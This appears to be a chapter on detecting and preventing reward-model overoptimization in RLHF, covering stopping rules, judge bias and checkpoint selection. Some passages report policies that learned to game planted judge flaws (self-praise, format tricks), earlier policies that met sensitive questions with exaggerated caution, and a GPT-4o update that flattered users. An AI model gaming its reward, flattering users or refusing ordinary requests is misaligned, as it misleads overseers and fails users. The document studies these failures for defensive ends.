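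Bai, Jones and colleagues acknowledged that their two models probably shared some errors, because both learned from the same pool of raters and the same kinds of answers. A second model from another model family, trained on other people's preferences, should share fewer errors with the first. It can also be large, since it only has to run at checkpoints. In these experiments, larger second models separated good policies from bad ones more clearly.

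Splitting the data means each reward model learns from only half the comparisons. A developer could retrain on all the data before the final run, but a better reward model usually moves the peak, so the stopping point found with half the data would no longer apply.

The same team also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from its later runs. The crowdworkers preferred the trained snapshots, but by much less than the reward model predicted. The reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the reward model scored those conversations instead, a significant part of the gap disappeared. A gap between predicted and human ratings can therefore come from a change of prompts, and a developer who attributes the whole gap to overoptimization may stop training too early.

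### A limit fixed in advance

The rule that needs the least computation is to stop training when KL reaches a set number of nats. The training program estimates KL by averaging log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers, and it already computes these log ratios if it applies a KL penalty.

Choosing the KL limit is the hard part. Fitting the coefficients in the formula for the peak requires gold scores, and the theory that the useful budget grows like log M gives a growth rate but no starting value. Limits borrowed from other projects vary widely. The final summarization policies from Stiennon and colleagues had a KL of 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Bai, Jones and colleagues reported only that KL in their dialogue runs was typically below 100.

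A pilot run on a small policy offers a better starting point. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found that gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both. A developer could therefore measure the peak on a small policy and reuse its KL for a larger one, keeping the reward model, prompts and optimizer settings the same. The larger run would still need a few direct checks around that value.

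A limit on training steps transfers even less well, because the timing of reward hacking depends on which flaw the policy finds. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a judge model by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score for a chosen feature, such as the policy praising its own answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the combined score and could track the score without the bonus separately.

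Exploitation was taken to start at the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both reached set thresholds. This step was found for 12 pairs of thresholds, and the most common result was used. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that answers with the feature were more likely than others to complete the task well.

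| Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

All three runs used the same instruction-following dataset, starting model and bonus, yet exploitation took four times as long to begin in one as in another. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, ordinary learning makes the feature more common, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner. The range for the format bonus also shows how much the apparent start of exploitation can depend on how that start is defined.

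### Judge models and benchmarks

A judge model can compare each checkpoint's answers with a fixed set of reference answers to produce a win rate. Ackermann and colleagues used this method to decide when to stop their runs. It requires generating and judging only a few hundred answers per checkpoint. But the judge may give high scores to the same flaws as the proxy reward does.

After training the policies in the planted-flaw experiment, Wang and colleagues tested them on an instruction-following benchmark and on Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

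| Training | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| RL without a planted flaw | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| RL with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| RL with a bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| RL with a bonus for a particular format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself was the worst at following instructions but scored highest on Arena-Hard. A developer who relied only on the Arena-Hard judge would have chosen it over the policy trained without the flaw. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits happened to match what the judge scores highly.

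Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid this problem and can detect the alignment tax, provided they test the skill being lost. They don't measure whether people like the policy's open-ended answers, so they are more useful for ruling out checkpoints than for choosing the best one.

A measure can also become less reliable as the policy changes. ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference. In the summarization project, it agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from the RL policy. Validating ROUGE before training would have made it seem more reliable than it was on the RL policy's summaries.

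*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how well the proxy agrees with an independent measure of quality, and investigating whenever agreement weakens while the proxy score rises. It also warns that a check on a fixed set of old cases can keep passing while the system's behavior changes. For RLHF, the check should therefore use fresh answers from the current checkpoint. Labeling 400 pairs estimates the agreement rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a useful reward model from one that is close to guessing.

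### Holding each reward at its useful limit

When the reward combines several scores, there may be no stopping point that suits them all. Bai, Jones and colleagues had this problem with helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of their earlier policies responded to every remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Stopping earlier would have left the policies even less helpful, so the researchers trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts instead.

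Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such cases in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One measured how well the words and phrases in the model's reply matched the real reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a stand-in for true quality.

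In one study, researchers first trained policies on one of two rewards at a time to find each reward's proxy point, the value at which quality began to fall. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. The best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated, and using that pair as targets gave better results.

In one study, the best-performing method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while each reward meets its target. Each reward has a weight that grows while the reward is below target and shrinks while it is above. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down. The run can therefore continue without the rewards climbing indefinitely. In runs three times the usual length, this method was more stable than ordinary PPO.

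The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high also reduced quality. The proxy points may also not transfer exactly, because the team found them in runs without a KL penalty but applied them in runs that minimized KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, penalized policies reached the same proxy reward at a lower KL, and gold reward depended only on KL. If that held here, the constrained policies would stop short of the peak, though that is safer than overshooting it.

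Finding the targets took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for them within one run of twice the usual length. Their program trains the policy to meet a set of targets, measures its quality, and uses the results to propose new targets. This worked well and used far less computation, although the search sometimes settled on a local optimum. Both methods depend on measuring true quality, which in a real project would mean pausing to collect human ratings.

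*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a single learned reward model. It repeated the search for the proxy point and used the lowest estimate. This guards against variation between runs but gives up some quality when that estimate is too low.

### Detecting trouble during a run

The harmlessness example suggests that a developer can check for warning signs without collecting new data, by comparing the policy's current rewards with the rewards of the answers in the preference data. If most of the policy's answers score higher than nearly anything in the data, the reward model has little basis for judging them. Ackermann and colleagues' work suggests the gradient norm as another sign, since it rises in sharp regions where the reward model tends to be less accurate.

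Other detectors examine the answers or the models' internal states. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that tracking features such as answer length catches only known exploits. It describes an alternative that tests the evaluator during training by making controlled changes to the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches logged prompts, answers and scores for the point where exploitation began.

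*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) chooses when to stop training with a detector called MOP, which flags answers that have become outliers in the reward model's internal representation. Stopping a Llama 2 7B run on this signal gave a higher win rate than training to the end or training with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the win rates may reflect its biases.

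A simpler approach is to stop when an outside score falls several times in a row. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing platform on which 60% of RLHF runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving. Their rule stops a run after two consecutive drops in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. It caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the improving ones, whereas stopping every run at a fixed fraction of its length ended 64.5% of the improving runs early.

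Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%, because two drops then took most of the run to appear. When the rule required four drops, it almost never triggered.

These figures depend on the simulated curves. Zhang and colleagues assumed that healthy runs improve until the end, but real runs often level off. If true quality is flat and every score has independent noise, ten evaluations will include two consecutive drops 77% of the time by chance, and three consecutive drops 23% of the time. Stopping on such a false alarm does little harm if quality stays flat, but it would end a run that was about to improve again.

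### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and a developer tests each with 400 comparisons. Each score has a standard error of 2.45 percentage points. The highest of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 63.8% on average. Testing it again on 400 fresh prompts would give 60% on average.

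Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can still be worthwhile when the checkpoints really differ. If their true win rates also vary with a standard deviation of 2.45 points, the winner will score about 65.3% on average and have a true win rate of about 62.7%. That is 2.7 points better than a random pick, though the gain measured by the score is 5.3 points.

The bias grows with the number of candidates. A developer who compares ten checkpoints from each of five runs with different values of β has 50 candidates. If all were equally good, the winner's score would be about 5.5 points too high.

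The chosen checkpoint may have scored well partly by chance, so the final test should use prompts that played no part in the choice. Stiennon and colleagues reserved 1,913 articles for selecting models during development and excluded them from their final evaluations. New prompts don't correct for a biased judge, though. A judge model that consistently overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too, so the final test should also use people or a different judge.

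Averaging each checkpoint's score with those of its two neighbors makes the best checkpoint easier to identify. It cuts the noise by a factor of about 1.7 and distorts the scores little near the peak, where true quality changes slowly. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts also makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually easy set of prompts then raises all the scores.

### What averaging the weights changes

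When a developer averages the policy's weights over training, the resulting model is one that never generated any of the training answers. InstructGPT used a moving average with a decay of 0.992, which kept 99.2% of its old value at each update, so the policy weights it combined had a mean age of 0.992/0.008, or 124, updates.

If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the averaged model is roughly where the policy was 124 versions earlier, so its quality should peak later in the run than the current policy's. Assuming one version per update, the delay is about 3% of a standard InstructGPT run of 4,000 updates. With a decay of 0.999, it would be 999 updates, or about a quarter of the run.

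The logged reward and KL describe the current policy, which generates the training answers. The developer therefore has to generate and score answers from the averaged model as well, or they will choose its checkpoint using the current policy's results.

Averaging weights also makes neighboring checkpoints more alike. At a decay of 0.992, 45% of a running average still comes from the average saved 100 versions earlier. The exact step therefore matters less, but evaluation noise still inflates the winning checkpoint's score. Lin and colleagues averaged the starting and final weights, which means choosing a mixing ratio instead of a step. Trying many ratios creates the same selection bias as trying many checkpoints.

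### When quality and capabilities peak at different times

The checkpoint that people like best may already have lost abilities that an earlier one had. This doesn't happen in every run. In Bai, Jones and colleagues' experiments, RLHF sharply reduced small models' benchmark scores, but the average scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models rose when prompts contained no worked examples and held steady when prompts included them. An average can still hide a loss on one benchmark, and scores on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA did not improve.

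Suppose that a run produces these checkpoints (the numbers are illustrative):

| Step | Human win rate | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 70% |
| 400 | 61% | 69% |
| 600 | 64% | 66% |
| 800 | 65% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 57% |

The developer can discard the checkpoint at step 1,000 because the one at step 800 is better on both measures. The choice among the remaining checkpoints depends on how much the developer values reading ability.

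One option is to set a minimum score for an ability that the product can't do without. If the reading score must be at least 68%, step 400 is the best checkpoint that qualifies. The minimum should leave room for noise, because a score near 68% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a checkpoint can pass by luck.

Another option is to weigh the loss against the gain in win rate. If a point of reading score is worth half a point of win rate, step 600 ranks first. This works better when small losses are tolerable, but it can also accept a large loss in one ability if another improves enough. With either rule, setting the minimum or the weight before seeing the scores keeps the developer's preference for a particular checkpoint from influencing it.

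The developer can also try to create a better candidate by averaging the weights of step 800 with those of the starting model, as Lin and colleagues recommend. This might recover much of the reading score while keeping most of the gain in win rate. If no weighted average is good enough, the developer can do another run that includes pretraining text, which takes more compute.

### What developers have disclosed

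In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the second RL stage for its reasoning model lasted 1,700 steps but used learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400. The company had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. Restricting them to the final steps still allowed longer training on rule-based rewards.

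Evaluations and user trials can fail to catch a bad checkpoint, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users to an extreme. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which it encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days. The update's training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the user trial may have favored the same flattery that the reward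 did.
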